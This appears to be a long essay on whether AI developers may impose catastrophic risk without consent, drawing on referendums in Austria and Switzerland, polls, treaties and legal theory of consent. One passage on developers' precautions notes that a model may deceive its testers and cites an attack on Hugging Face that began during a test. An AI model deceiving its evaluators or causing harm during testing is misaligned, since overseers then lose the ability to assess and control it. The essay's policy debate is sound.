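AI's benefits could be as widespread as its risks. If a model helped to cure cancer, people who had never used it would gain. But the risks are far from reciprocal, because a few companies impose them and a farmer who has never been online can't impose anything comparable on those companies. Unlike a factory owner who pollutes a river but lives upstream, OpenAI's staff are exposed to the risk they create, since they would die too if AI killed all humans. But sharing a risk doesn't remove the need for consent, since the taxi driver needed permission even though he would also die in the crash.

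Mutual benefit also depends on when people judge it. Contractualists, who hold that an act must be justifiable to each person it affects, disagree about when that should be. Before anyone has been hurt, a pedestrian can see that roads improve her prospects, but if a car later kills her, her family may think the benefits of roads a poor justification. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends judging by the outcome as a viable option, but admits that this seems to prohibit many valuable activities.

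If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, the developer could not justify the outcome to anybody, because nobody would be better off. Whether the developer could justify the risk in advance would depend on the person. A patient with six months to live might accept a 10% risk of extinction for a good chance of a cure, but a healthy child has little reason to, and the developer would have to justify the risk to the child as well.

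Driving is also acceptable because the risk to each person is small. At 40,000 deaths a year, the top of Fridman's range, an American's chance of dying on the roads over ten years is about one in 850. Hubinger's estimate for AI over the same period, more than 10%, is at least 85 times as high. If the true figure is instead one in a million, AI is much safer than the roads in this respect. A risk threshold can't be used to judge whether AI is acceptable until someone knows whether its risk is above or below that threshold.

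Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small. This is a fair rule, because developers create the risk, profit from it and have the best access to the evidence. Drivers, similarly, have to make sure their brakes work without waiting for pedestrians to prove that they don't. The rule's drawback is that it would also block a safe model if its developer couldn't prove it was safe.

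Drivers must take precautions too, such as staying sober and keeping to the speed limit. AI developers also take precautions, including testing before release. Häggström considers these tests fundamentally inadequate, partly because a model may deceive its testers and partly because running a model internally to test it may already be dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test about a year after he wrote this, supports the second worry. He is somewhat too harsh, because tests do find faults that developers then correct. But a precaution justifies a remaining risk only if that risk is acceptable, and nobody can yet say how much risk of catastrophe the tests leave. Van de Poel's conditions, such as gradual release and the ability to stop, are further precautions against the same uncertainty.

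Finally, drivers carry insurance so they can pay the people they injure. Endörfer describes compensation as a compromise between forbidding highly beneficial activities and letting people pursue them at others' expense. Compensation would work for many of AI's harms. If an agent damaged a hospital's computers, the developer could pay for the repairs, provided the hospital could trace the agent and the developer had enough money.

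*Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* argues that some harms can't be compensated but can be repaired, and that it is wrong to risk more harm of this kind than people could realistically repair. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay compensation, receive it or repair anything. A ban on any risk of irreparable harm would also rule out driving, which can kill pedestrians, so a defensible rule has to consider how large and how likely the harm is.

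These considerations suggest a better principle than step 1. People may impose a risk of serious harm on others without asking if those others share in the benefits, the risk to each is known to be small, and whoever imposes it takes proper precautions and can make up for most of the harm. This allows careful driving, and it allows a company to deploy an ordinary customer service chatbot without asking bystanders if the chatbot's mistakes are minor and the company corrects them. It doesn't allow a company to impose a risk of extinction that is substantial, or that could be for all the company knows. The objection to imposing such a risk is that the company can't justify it to the people it endangers, whether or not it could have asked them.

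### How much risk of extinction is acceptable?

Even the strictest critic has to accept some chance of catastrophe. Häggström thinks that crossing a street carries a tiny chance of setting off a global disaster, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. He would not have objected to the release of GPT-5 if its chance of destroying civilisation had been one in 10<sup>30</sup>.

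Häggström is less comfortable with a one-in-a-million chance of everyone dying. With eight billion people alive, that means 8,000 expected deaths, which is a lot for a single product. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who studies existential risk, conservatively estimates that 10<sup>16</sup> people could live on Earth in the future. Counting them would raise the expected loss to ten billion lives. Häggström takes the figure of 8,000 seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because philosophers disagree about how to act on very small chances of enormous harm. He now avoids arguments about people in the distant future, since a danger to everyone alive should be reason enough to act.

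The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *Should GPT exist?* in 2023, while he was working at OpenAI. In it, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in order for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, where answers exist. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

Aaronson's "Faust parameter" is the risk he would accept in return for answers to the deepest questions in science and philosophy. He puts it at 2%. Häggström presents it more broadly, as the level of risk below which Aaronson sees no good reason to halt AI development, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Aaronson does hope that it will, but that hope isn't part of his definition. Someone with a Faust parameter of 2% could consistently refuse even a 0.1% risk for a slightly better chatbot,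 which offers nothing comparable to those answers.

Häggström adds that it would be a mistake to apply the limit separately to each release. If a 2% risk of extinction were acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new version of Claude and Gemini. If each release independently carries that risk, humanity's chance of survival first falls below one half at the 35th release, when it is about 49% (0.98^35). To keep the total risk over 35 releases to 2%, each could carry no more than about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

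The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, which may not be true. Suppose there is a 2% chance that all these models share a flaw that makes them deadly, and that otherwise they are all harmless. Then the total risk is 2% however many models the companies release. But later models may be more dangerous because they are more capable, and the total could then be higher than Häggström's. His main point holds in either case. A company that counts only the risk from its own next release will underestimate what the industry as a whole is asking people to bear.

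Even people with the same Faust parameter could disagree about whether to proceed if they estimate the danger differently. Astral Codex Ten (2023) listed estimates from people who were already concerned about AI, ranging from Aaronson's 2% to more than 90% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about the danger. Häggström puts the current risk well into double digits and says only that his own Faust parameter is far below that.

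In the legend, Faust bargained with his own soul, but if Aaronson took his 2% gamble, he would impose the same risk on a neighbour who would accept none.

### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

AI companies can defend themselves by pointing to the benefits of what they build and the harm of delaying it. When people ask who gave OpenAI the right to release its models on an unsuspecting world, Aaronson replies that one could ask the same about the printing press, electricity and cars. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks every new technology needs everyone's permission, but a weaker one to someone worried about extinction, because no plausible accident with a printing press could have killed everyone.

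Aaronson also argues that caution can do great harm. Activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s were sure they were saving the world. On his account, they made nuclear power so expensive that countries burned more fossil fuels, which helped cause today's climate crisis. People who want to stop AI might be making a similar mistake, and people who die of diseases that AI could have cured would never have consented to the delay.

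This is a serious objection to treating "no" as automatically safe. But countries that gave up nuclear power could still build reactors later, though at a cost, whereas extinction is irreversible. The futurist David Wood also replies that AI without the most dangerous features could deliver the humanitarian and economic benefits that leaders hope for. If he is right, those benefits don't justify the extra risk those features bring. Yampolskiy's example of a system that only predicts how proteins fold fits this suggestion. It is uncertain how far the suggestion extends, since frontier models are useful in large part because they can do many different things.

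The other main defence is that the danger will exist whether or not a particular company takes part. Häggström thinks this belief is one reason companies continue despite knowing the risks, and quotes Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible". Other reasons include companies' confidence that they can handle the danger, commercial pressure, and each company's belief that humanity will be better off if it builds superintelligence before its rivals do.

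If the belief is true, it can justify a lot. Suppose the total risk of catastrophe is 12% if the most careful company withdraws and 10% if it stays. By staying, that company makes everyone safer, including people who never agreed to its work. A ban on that company alone would raise the risk to the people it was meant to protect.

It is hard to know whether the numbers look like this. They do only if the company is more careful than its rivals and its presence doesn't push them to move faster. The industry's history gives some reason for doubt. As Häggström tells it, DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders had similar ideals but distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI later led to the founding of Anthropic and xAI. Each group may have been sincere, but each added a competitor. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson recalls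 friends asking whether OpenAI had endangered the world by drawing Google into a race.

Häggström compares companies that follow this reasoning to people who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, they end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Every company can believe its rivals are more reckless, but they can't all be right. He stresses that explaining why a company takes part in a race doesn't excuse it.

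People often make the same defence about competition between countries, usually by warning about China. Häggström replies that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be keener than American ones to destroy the world, and Wood similarly thinks that restraining dangerous AI is in each powerful leader's interest. This is plausible if the leaders agree about the danger, but a leader who thinks the risk is negligible, or who suspects the other side of cheating, may still prefer to race. Häggström calls for strict regulation in the United States, followed shortly by binding international agreements, and admits that these will be hard to achieve.

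A company that sincerely relies on the competition defence should welcome such rules. If it builds dangerous systems only because others would build worse ones, a rule that reliably stopped everyone would remove its reason to continue. A company that opposed even a fair and enforceable rule would need another justification for the risk.

The defence also lets the company judge its own case. If the taxi driver said that a worse driver was about to take the wheel and jump the bridge anyway, his passengers would want to know whether this was true, and they would still expect a say in what to do. Häggström accepts that eight billion people can't each have a veto, but he believes that AI companies still need democratic consent from the population at large. He thinks they would need it even if nobody died, because success would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society. He writes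 that countries would need elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaigns and voters who were well informed about it, neither of which he saw in August 2025.

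## Can a society consent on behalf of its members?

The democratic consent that Häggström wants from the public would be collective consent. This is authorisation that a group gives through a shared procedure, such as a vote, and it binds the members who disagreed.

### How a vote differs from a signature

Suppose a town votes to add fluoride to its water. A resident who voted against it will drink the fluoride anyway, and it would be odd to say that she has consented. She has reasons to put up with the decision, because everyone had one vote, her side had its say and she can campaign to reverse it. But a surgeon could not use such reasons to justify operating on someone. If nineteen patients on a ward voted to have the twentieth patient's gallbladder removed, the surgeon would still need that patient's consent.

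Each patient can decide about their own gallbladder, but a town has to make a single decision about its water supply. Releasing an AI model that might harm everyone is more like the decision about water, so a vote is at least a suitable kind of procedure for it.

In *Disconsents*, the law professors Levinson and Pozen (2026) describe elections as the way citizens collectively consent to who governs them. This works only if there is "losers' consent", meaning that the losers accept the result while still believing they were right. Levinson and Pozen note that, unlike most individual consent, this involves no particular bargain, and nobody expects each person to get what she wants in the near term. Losers have a reason to accept defeat if they can expect to win another time.

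One reason to accept losing a vote on taxes is that you can try again at the next election. A vote to accept a substantial risk of extinction would remove that reason, because if AI did cause extinction, there would be no later elections.

Collective consent also doesn't satisfy step 1 of the argument, which requires consent from each person exposed to the risk. A defender of voting has to replace that step with a weaker principle, perhaps that nobody may expose a population to serious risk unless a fair procedure has authorised it. Even then, voters would be authorising systems that the developers themselves don't fully understand.

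### Green's "societal informed consent"

Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, wants elected representatives to speak for the people whom consent forms leave out. *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?* (Green, 2023) starts with the example of a self-driving car whose buyer signs forms that protect the manufacturer, although the pedestrian it hits has not signed any. Green says engineering ethicists have discussed societal informed consent for more than a decade, but the idea has not reached wider society.

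Green concedes that giving everyone in the United States a detailed consent form would be "incredibly impractical". He relies instead on elected officials, who in theory already look after the public's interests in areas such as education and crime. If they don't decide, he expects companies' lawyers to do so by writing terms that place all the risk on users and ignore everybody else.

He thinks society "certainly does not consent" to the doomsday scenarios, so the government should try to prevent them. He wants a society-wide conversation about harder cases, such as self-driving cars that occasionally kill bystanders or medical AI that may let some patients die.

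Green settles the doomsday case too quickly. AI companies are in effect asking society to accept an unknown chance of doomsday, not doomsday itself, in return for uncertain benefits, and reasonable people may disagree about whether to accept. A conversation also need not lead to a decision. Green doesn't say what question officials should ask or what answer would stop a product, so a company could take part and release its model the next day.

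Representatives are better placed than voters to understand the subject, because a legislator can call witnesses, hire advisers and spend months on one bill. But if she follows her own judgement rather than her voters' instructions, her approval is more like a guardian's permission than a patient's consent. Most laws are made this way and are legitimate, but defenders of representative government don't normally claim that citizens have given informed consent to them.

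### Austria votes on a finished power station

In 1978 Austria held a national vote on a risky technology, nuclear power, after it had already built a plant at Zwentendorf, in Lower Austria. Construction had started in 1972. The historian Bayer reports in *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich* that in the early 1970s over half of local people favoured the plant and more than 30% were indifferent.

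As doubts grew, the government began an information campaign in the autumn of 1976. It assumed that people opposed nuclear power because they didn't know enough about it, so it arranged public debates around the country where experts would present both sides. Opponents filled the halls, accused the experts of working for the nuclear lobby, and challenged their authority in front of the national media. The campaign ended up strengthening the anti-nuclear movement.

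The main opposition party, the conservative ÖVP, supported nuclear power in principle but declared in the summer of 1978 that the safety questions were unresolved. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky's Social Democrats did not want to take sole responsibility for starting the plant, so he called a referendum. In July, parliament had passed a law on the peaceful use of nuclear energy that would put Zwentendorf into operation, and the ballot asked whether that law should take effect.

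On 5 November 1978, 1,606,777 people voted no and 1,576,709 voted yes, or 50.5% to 49.5%, on a turnout of 64%. The result would have been different if about 15,000 of the no voters had voted yes. In December, parliament unanimously banned nuclear power, and both large parties said that only another referendum could reverse the ban. The government tried to arrange one in 1985 but failed. The Chernobyl disaster ended these efforts a year later, and the plant at Zwentendorf never operated.

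Austrian voters knew that the plant was ready and that experts disagreed about its safety, but nobody could give them a well-tested figure for the chance of a serious accident. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island was four months away. Even Chernobyl doesn't show that they judged Zwentendorf correctly, because the Soviet reactor had a very different design.

It is also unclear what question the voters were answering. During the campaign, Kreisky said, "I do not want to say that I will definitely not resign." According to the House of Austrian History's page *1974–1978*, ÖVP members then campaigned particularly hard against the plant. Someone who liked nuclear power but disliked Kreisky now had a reason to vote no. Bayer thinks party politics decided the result, above all the ÖVP's failure to call for a yes vote, since many people in its strongholds stayed at home. The referendum settled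 what would happen to the plant, but it is weak evidence of what Austrians thought about nuclear risk.

### Switzerland votes for a pause

In Switzerland, citizens who collect enough signatures can put a constitutional amendment to a national vote. Farmers, environmentalists and consumer groups did this after parliament refused to suspend the use of genetically modified organisms. Their amendment, set out in the Bundeskanzlei's *Bundesbeschluss über die Volksinitiative «für Lebensmittel aus gentechnikfreier Landwirtschaft»* (2006), kept Swiss farming free of genetic engineering for five years. It banned importing and selling modified seeds and plants to be grown outdoors, and modified animals for producing food. It did not ban research, or imported food made from modified crops.

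The Bundesrat, Switzerland's government, argued that the pause would achieve nothing because the law already banned modified farm animals and required a long approval process for modified crops, which no Swiss farmer had yet grown. On 27 November 2005, voters accepted the amendment anyway, by 1,125,835 votes to 896,482, with a majority in every canton (Bundesrat, 2006). The pause took effect the same day. It was meant to last five years, but Parliament has extended it several times and it has now lasted about two decades.

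Many voters had misunderstood the proposal. *Analyse der eidgenössischen Volksabstimmung vom 27. Nov. 2005* (Hirter and Linder, 2005) reports a survey of 1,015 eligible voters after the ballot. Of those who had voted, 68% thought the proposal was a general ban on genetic engineering, and about a third knew that it applied only to Swiss farming. The misunderstanding was equally common among supporters and opponents.

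Some people even voted for the wrong side by mistake. According to *Denkpause bei Gentechprodukten* (Menzi, 2010), 13% of no voters wanted to reject genetic engineering and so should have voted yes. If that share held nationally, about 117,000 people voted against their own intentions, and the yes vote would otherwise have been about 61% instead of 55.7%. Yes won in Switzerland despite these mistakes. In Austria, if one in a hundred no voters had made a similar mistake and nobody had made the opposite one, correcting those votes would have reversed the result.

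None of this confusion came from gaps in what experts knew. Anyone could look up what the amendment covered, and more than two thirds of voters said they had studied the government's booklet on the vote. The confused voters were like a trial volunteer who signs the consent form without understanding that she might get a placebo.

Voters' reasons were better than their grasp of the details. Three in four yes voters said that opposition to genetic engineering was their main reason, but many of them did not reject it for ever. Menzi explains that they wanted to wait until research had advanced and the possible effects were clear. They recognised that the experts' knowledge was incomplete and voted for a delay, which people can sensibly do without understanding how scientists modify a gene.

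The Austrians and the Swiss both voted to keep a technology out. In medicine, a refusal can be valid even when it rests on a misunderstanding that would invalidate consent. If the same is true of electorates, poorly informed voters might be entitled to refuse a technology they don't know enough to approve. But a patient who refuses an operation decides only for herself, while the Swiss majority also decided for farmers who might have wanted to plant modified crops.

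An earlier Swiss vote is closer to consent. In 1992, voters accepted a constitutional article on gene technology, and the authorities based more detailed laws on it. Voters could approve a system for regulating future products without being able to assess every one.

### Can voters authorise what nobody understands?

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed how a group can be more likely to be right than any of its members. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with a right answer, and each independently has a 55% chance of getting it right. The majority will be right about 84% of the time, and a larger group will do better. But if each person is only guessing, with a 50% chance of being right, the majority will be right half the time, however many people vote. If they all follow the same few experts, their votes aren't independent, and they will share the experts' mistakes.

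Voting can combine knowledge spread among many people, but it can't produce knowledge that nobody has. If a ballot asked whether a future model would ever turn against humans, the experts' ignorance would be as much of a problem for the electorate as for a single user.

But voters don't have to answer that question. They can decide who may approve a model, what evidence the developer must provide, which uses to forbid and when the permission runs out. A ballot might ask them to accept a law like this:

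> Developers need a licence from an independent agency to release a general-purpose AI model more capable than any now on sale. The agency must refuse a licence if it cannot set a credible upper limit on the risk to the public, and it must publish its reasons. Nobody can yet measure this risk precisely, so the agency may refuse safe models or approve unsafe ones. This law expires after three years unless parliament renews it.

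An ordinary voter can understand this proposal and could have good reasons to oppose it, such as distrust of the agency or the harm delay could cause. The agency would know no more than the experts, but the law would specify what it must do when the experts didn't know. Whether the default should be yes or no depends partly on how people weigh safety against progress, and computer scientists have no special authority on that question. The proposal resembles Steinberg's idea that institutions can make consent valid under radical ignorance, except that here the public would choose the institution.

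An obvious weakness of the proposal is the word "credible", which leaves much of the decision to the agency. Voters would authorise its judgement without knowing what it will approve. That is normal in representative government, but it makes the agency's independence very important.

The expiry date helps only if people can undo what happens in the meantime. Swiss farmers could have planted modified crops in the sixth year if parliament had let the ban lapse. Zwentendorf's owners kept the plant mothballed for several years, and a second referendum in that time could have opened it. If Austrians had voted yes, a later government could have shut the plant but would still have had its radioactive waste.

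AI decisions also vary in how easily they can be reversed. A legislature can take chatbots out of schools or stop a benefits agency from using an AI tool, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. No one could reverse a decision that had led to human extinction. Collective authorisation is therefore most convincing for uses of AI that a later majority could stop, and least convincing for taking the risk of extinction, which worries Yampolskiy most.

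Even a reversible decision may last longer than people expect. According to Bayer, Austrian opinion moved clearly in favour of starting Zwentendorf in the years after the referendum, but Austria never held a second vote. The Swiss pause has lasted many years beyond its original term. Those delays kept a technology out, but if hospitals and government offices came to depend on AI, similar inertia would make it hard to remove.

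### What has the public been asked about AI?

No country has asked its voters whether companies should build superintelligent AI. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, would come close to requiring this. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. The signatories include Hinton and Bengio.

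Of the two conditions, scientific consensus would supply the understanding that experts now lack, and public support would supply the authorisation. Both are required, so a majority vote could not override scientists' doubts about safety, and scientists could not proceed without public support. Unlike Yampolskiy's permanent ban, the statement allows that people may one day know enough. But it doesn't specify how to measure either condition or which public has to give its support. Signatories express their own wishes by signing it, but they don't authorise anything on anyone else's behalf.

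At about the same time, the institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults. In it, 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported the existing course of fast, unregulated development. The sample is large enough for a national poll, but the wording makes the result hard to interpret. The 64% combines people who want to wait with people who want a permanent ban. The wording also leaves out the drawbacks of waiting, and some respondents might have answered differently if told that medical treatments would arrive later. The institute also campaigns on this issue, which is a reason to look for similar results from other pollsters.

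Still, it is hard to read the poll as permission to race to superintelligence. No poll could show that the American public has authorised this, because people who answer a pollster know that nothing will happen as a result, and they have usually had no chance to hear the arguments.

Governments have acted on AI without asking voters. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An elected president signed it, which connects it somewhat to voters, but Congress did not vote on it. It also consists of the companies' promises about their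 own conduct, which do not amount to consent from the public.

Laws are better candidates for authorisation, because elected legislators debate them, courts can enforce them and later majorities can repeal them. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act, completed in 2026, will require large developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. A legislature that regulates an activity usually accepts that it may continue, so the Act arguably gives developers New York's qualified permission. But the legislators decided how companies should manage the risk. They did not estimate the risk of catastrophe and conclude that New Yorkers should bear it, and they could not have made that decision for people in Ohio or Kenya.

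The European Union changed its AI Act in July 2026. The changes postponed the duties on high-risk systems, some of them until August 2028, and added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). Legislators can evidently set firm limits when they understand the harm, but they have found it harder to decide about harms that experts can't yet describe.

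Smaller decisions may be easier to authorise properly. In the Newsweek opinion piece *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, the artist and researcher Daly (2026) proposes a procedure for public agencies and school boards that want to buy AI. Before signing a contract, they would publish a plain account of what data the system needs, who can use the data and who can suspend the system. People affected would have time to question the terms, and the agency would have to explain which of their concerns had changed the final agreement. That last requirement makes it harder for an agency to hold a consultation and ignore it. The procedure still falls short of consent because the agency could listen to every objection and sign anyway, though parents could at least vote out a school board that did so.

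### People without a vote

In the early 1970s, about 20,000 people in the Austrian province of Vorarlberg protested against a planned Swiss nuclear power station at Rüthi, a few kilometres from the Vorarlberg town of Feldkirch. An accident there could have harmed Vorarlberg's residents as much as their Swiss neighbours, but they had no vote in Switzerland. They could, however, put pressure on their own government, which came out against the project. In the 1978 referendum, 84.4% of Vorarlberg's voters rejected Zwentendorf, although the plant was at the other end of the country.

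Foreigners have the same complaint about AI on a much larger scale. If Americans voted to accept the risks of a frontier model, they would be accepting them on behalf of the rest of the world too. Governments could address this with a treaty in which each country consents for its own people. But states can refuse treaties, so requiring every state to agree would bring back the veto problem, with about two hundred vetoes instead of eight billion.

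A state's agreement can also be a poor substitute for its people's. Levinson and Pozen describe how poorer countries joined bodies such as the World Trade Organization because staying out of the world economy would have done them too much harm. They cite the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who compared such consent to clicking "I Agree" on Microsoft's terms. Some governments disregard large parts of their own populations. A small country that accepted an AI treaty to keep its access to American models would be in much the same position as the benefit claimant who has to accept the software to get health insurance.

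These problems weaken a treaty's authority, but without a treaty, one or two countries usually decide alone. An agreement negotiated by most governments, with some protection for the weaker ones, would be considerably better even if it fell short of consent.

Future people can't vote or sign treaties. Present voters make many decisions for them, from building dams to running up public debt, and few people think this makes all such decisions illegitimate. But because future people can't take part, voters have a reason to prefer choices that their successors can change. An expiry date on a law gives the next generation a say, unless the law has already allowed something irreversible.

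### Companies have the facts

A vote can follow a fair procedure and still depend on information from people who want a particular result. AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own models. Austria's information campaign shows the risk. Once audiences had decided that the experts served the industry, even the experts' accurate statements may have done little good.

Unlike individual users, legislatures can compel companies to hand over documents and give independent evaluators access to their models, and can question company staff under oath. A vote should come after this, so that the companies' opponents can examine the evidence first.

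More disclosure would not be enough. Levinson and Pozen report that, across many fields, compulsory disclosure often gives people too little information, too much or the wrong kind, and fails to improve their decisions. Most Swiss voters misunderstood what a fairly short amendment covered, even though they had an official booklet on it. Voters on an AI law would need access to the facts, but also simple proposals and trusted organisations to explain them.

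### Silence and imaginary agreement

Some people might say that society has already consented, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and voters keep electing governments that allow them. This is an appeal to tacit consent, which people supposedly give by going along with an arrangement rather than explicitly agreeing to it.

The philosopher David Hume gave the standard reply in the eighteenth century. He compared a poor man who stays in his country to a man carried onto a ship while asleep. Staying on board doesn't show that he accepts the captain's authority, since he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Silence can count as consent only if people know it will be taken that way and could easily have objected. Most UK adults in the King's College London poll thought they would struggle to avoid exposure to AI, so their failure to avoid it is weak evidence that they accept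 it. Using a chatbot is better evidence that someone accepts that chatbot, but a student who uses one for her homework hasn't agreed to the development of superintelligence.

Election results don't clearly show consent either, because voters choose between parties on dozens of issues at once. Someone who votes for a party because of its tax policy hasn't endorsed its policy on AI. If AI had been the main issue in the campaign and the parties had disagreed about it, the winner could more plausibly claim a mandate.

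Hypothetical consent is more useful to lawmakers than to companies. Levinson and Pozen suggest that lawmakers can design mandatory rules to match the terms people would have accepted under ideal conditions, but they treat this as a replacement for consent. That fits the objection Wong reports, that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement.

### If consent is failing everywhere

Levinson and Pozen think the trouble with consent goes far beyond AI. They argue that over the past fifty years American law has come to rely more on consent while the conditions that make it meaningful have worsened. Their examples include privacy policies that nobody reads, plea bargains that defendants are afraid to refuse and jobs that workers can't afford to turn down. They describe this as a loss of faith in consent, but admit they know of no polling data that track it over time.

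Flawed consent to a phone contract is tolerable partly because the harm is limited and falls mostly on the person who signed. The harm from AI could be enormous and fall on everyone. So even if the law accepts flawed consent everywhere else, as a critic of the argument against AI could say, it isn't necessarily arbitrary to demand something better from AI companies.

Levinson and Pozen find that reformers respond to failing consent in four ways. One is to define consent down, for example by treating a click on an unread contract as agreement. An AI company does the same if it treats its number of users as proof of public approval. Lowering the standard in this way lets commerce continue but gives up much of the protection and control over one's own life that made consent worth having.

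Another response is to abandon consent and regulate directly, with bans, licences or compulsory standards. Levinson and Pozen think the case for keeping consent is weakest where it mainly serves some other goal and regularly fails to achieve it. Consent to catastrophic AI risk fits this description well. A bystander wants not to be killed, and a competent safety agency would protect her better than a consent form. Direct regulation is a worse substitute for consent where the goal is control over one's own life, as when a patient wants to decide whether to confide in a chatbot or a human therapist.

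Reformers can also strengthen the rules that protect consent. European data law requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and lets people withdraw it at any time. Similar rules for AI products would help users, but Levinson and Pozen think such reforms bring only modest improvements because they don't change the imbalance of power between the parties. The rules would also do nothing for people who never use the product.

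Levinson and Pozen favour changing the background conditions, for instance by reducing the market power of dominant companies or helping weaker parties to bargain together. They acknowledge a trade-off between two kinds of consent. A trade union gets its members a better deal partly by limiting what each can negotiate alone, and some workers would rather not pay for it. Voting on AI would involve the same trade-off, because people would gain some power over the companies only by agreeing to be bound by votes they lost.

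Americans may be less willing to make that agreement than they once were. Levinson and Pozen cite a poll in which nearly 70% of both Democrats and Republicans thought that democracy was "in danger of collapse", and they note that most Republican voters never accepted the result of the 2020 presidential election. Many of the leading AI companies are based in the United States, so a vote there would matter more than a vote almost anywhere else. If the losing side believed that the vote was rigged, or that the companies had bought it, the winners would struggle to persuade them that the resulting law showed society's consent.
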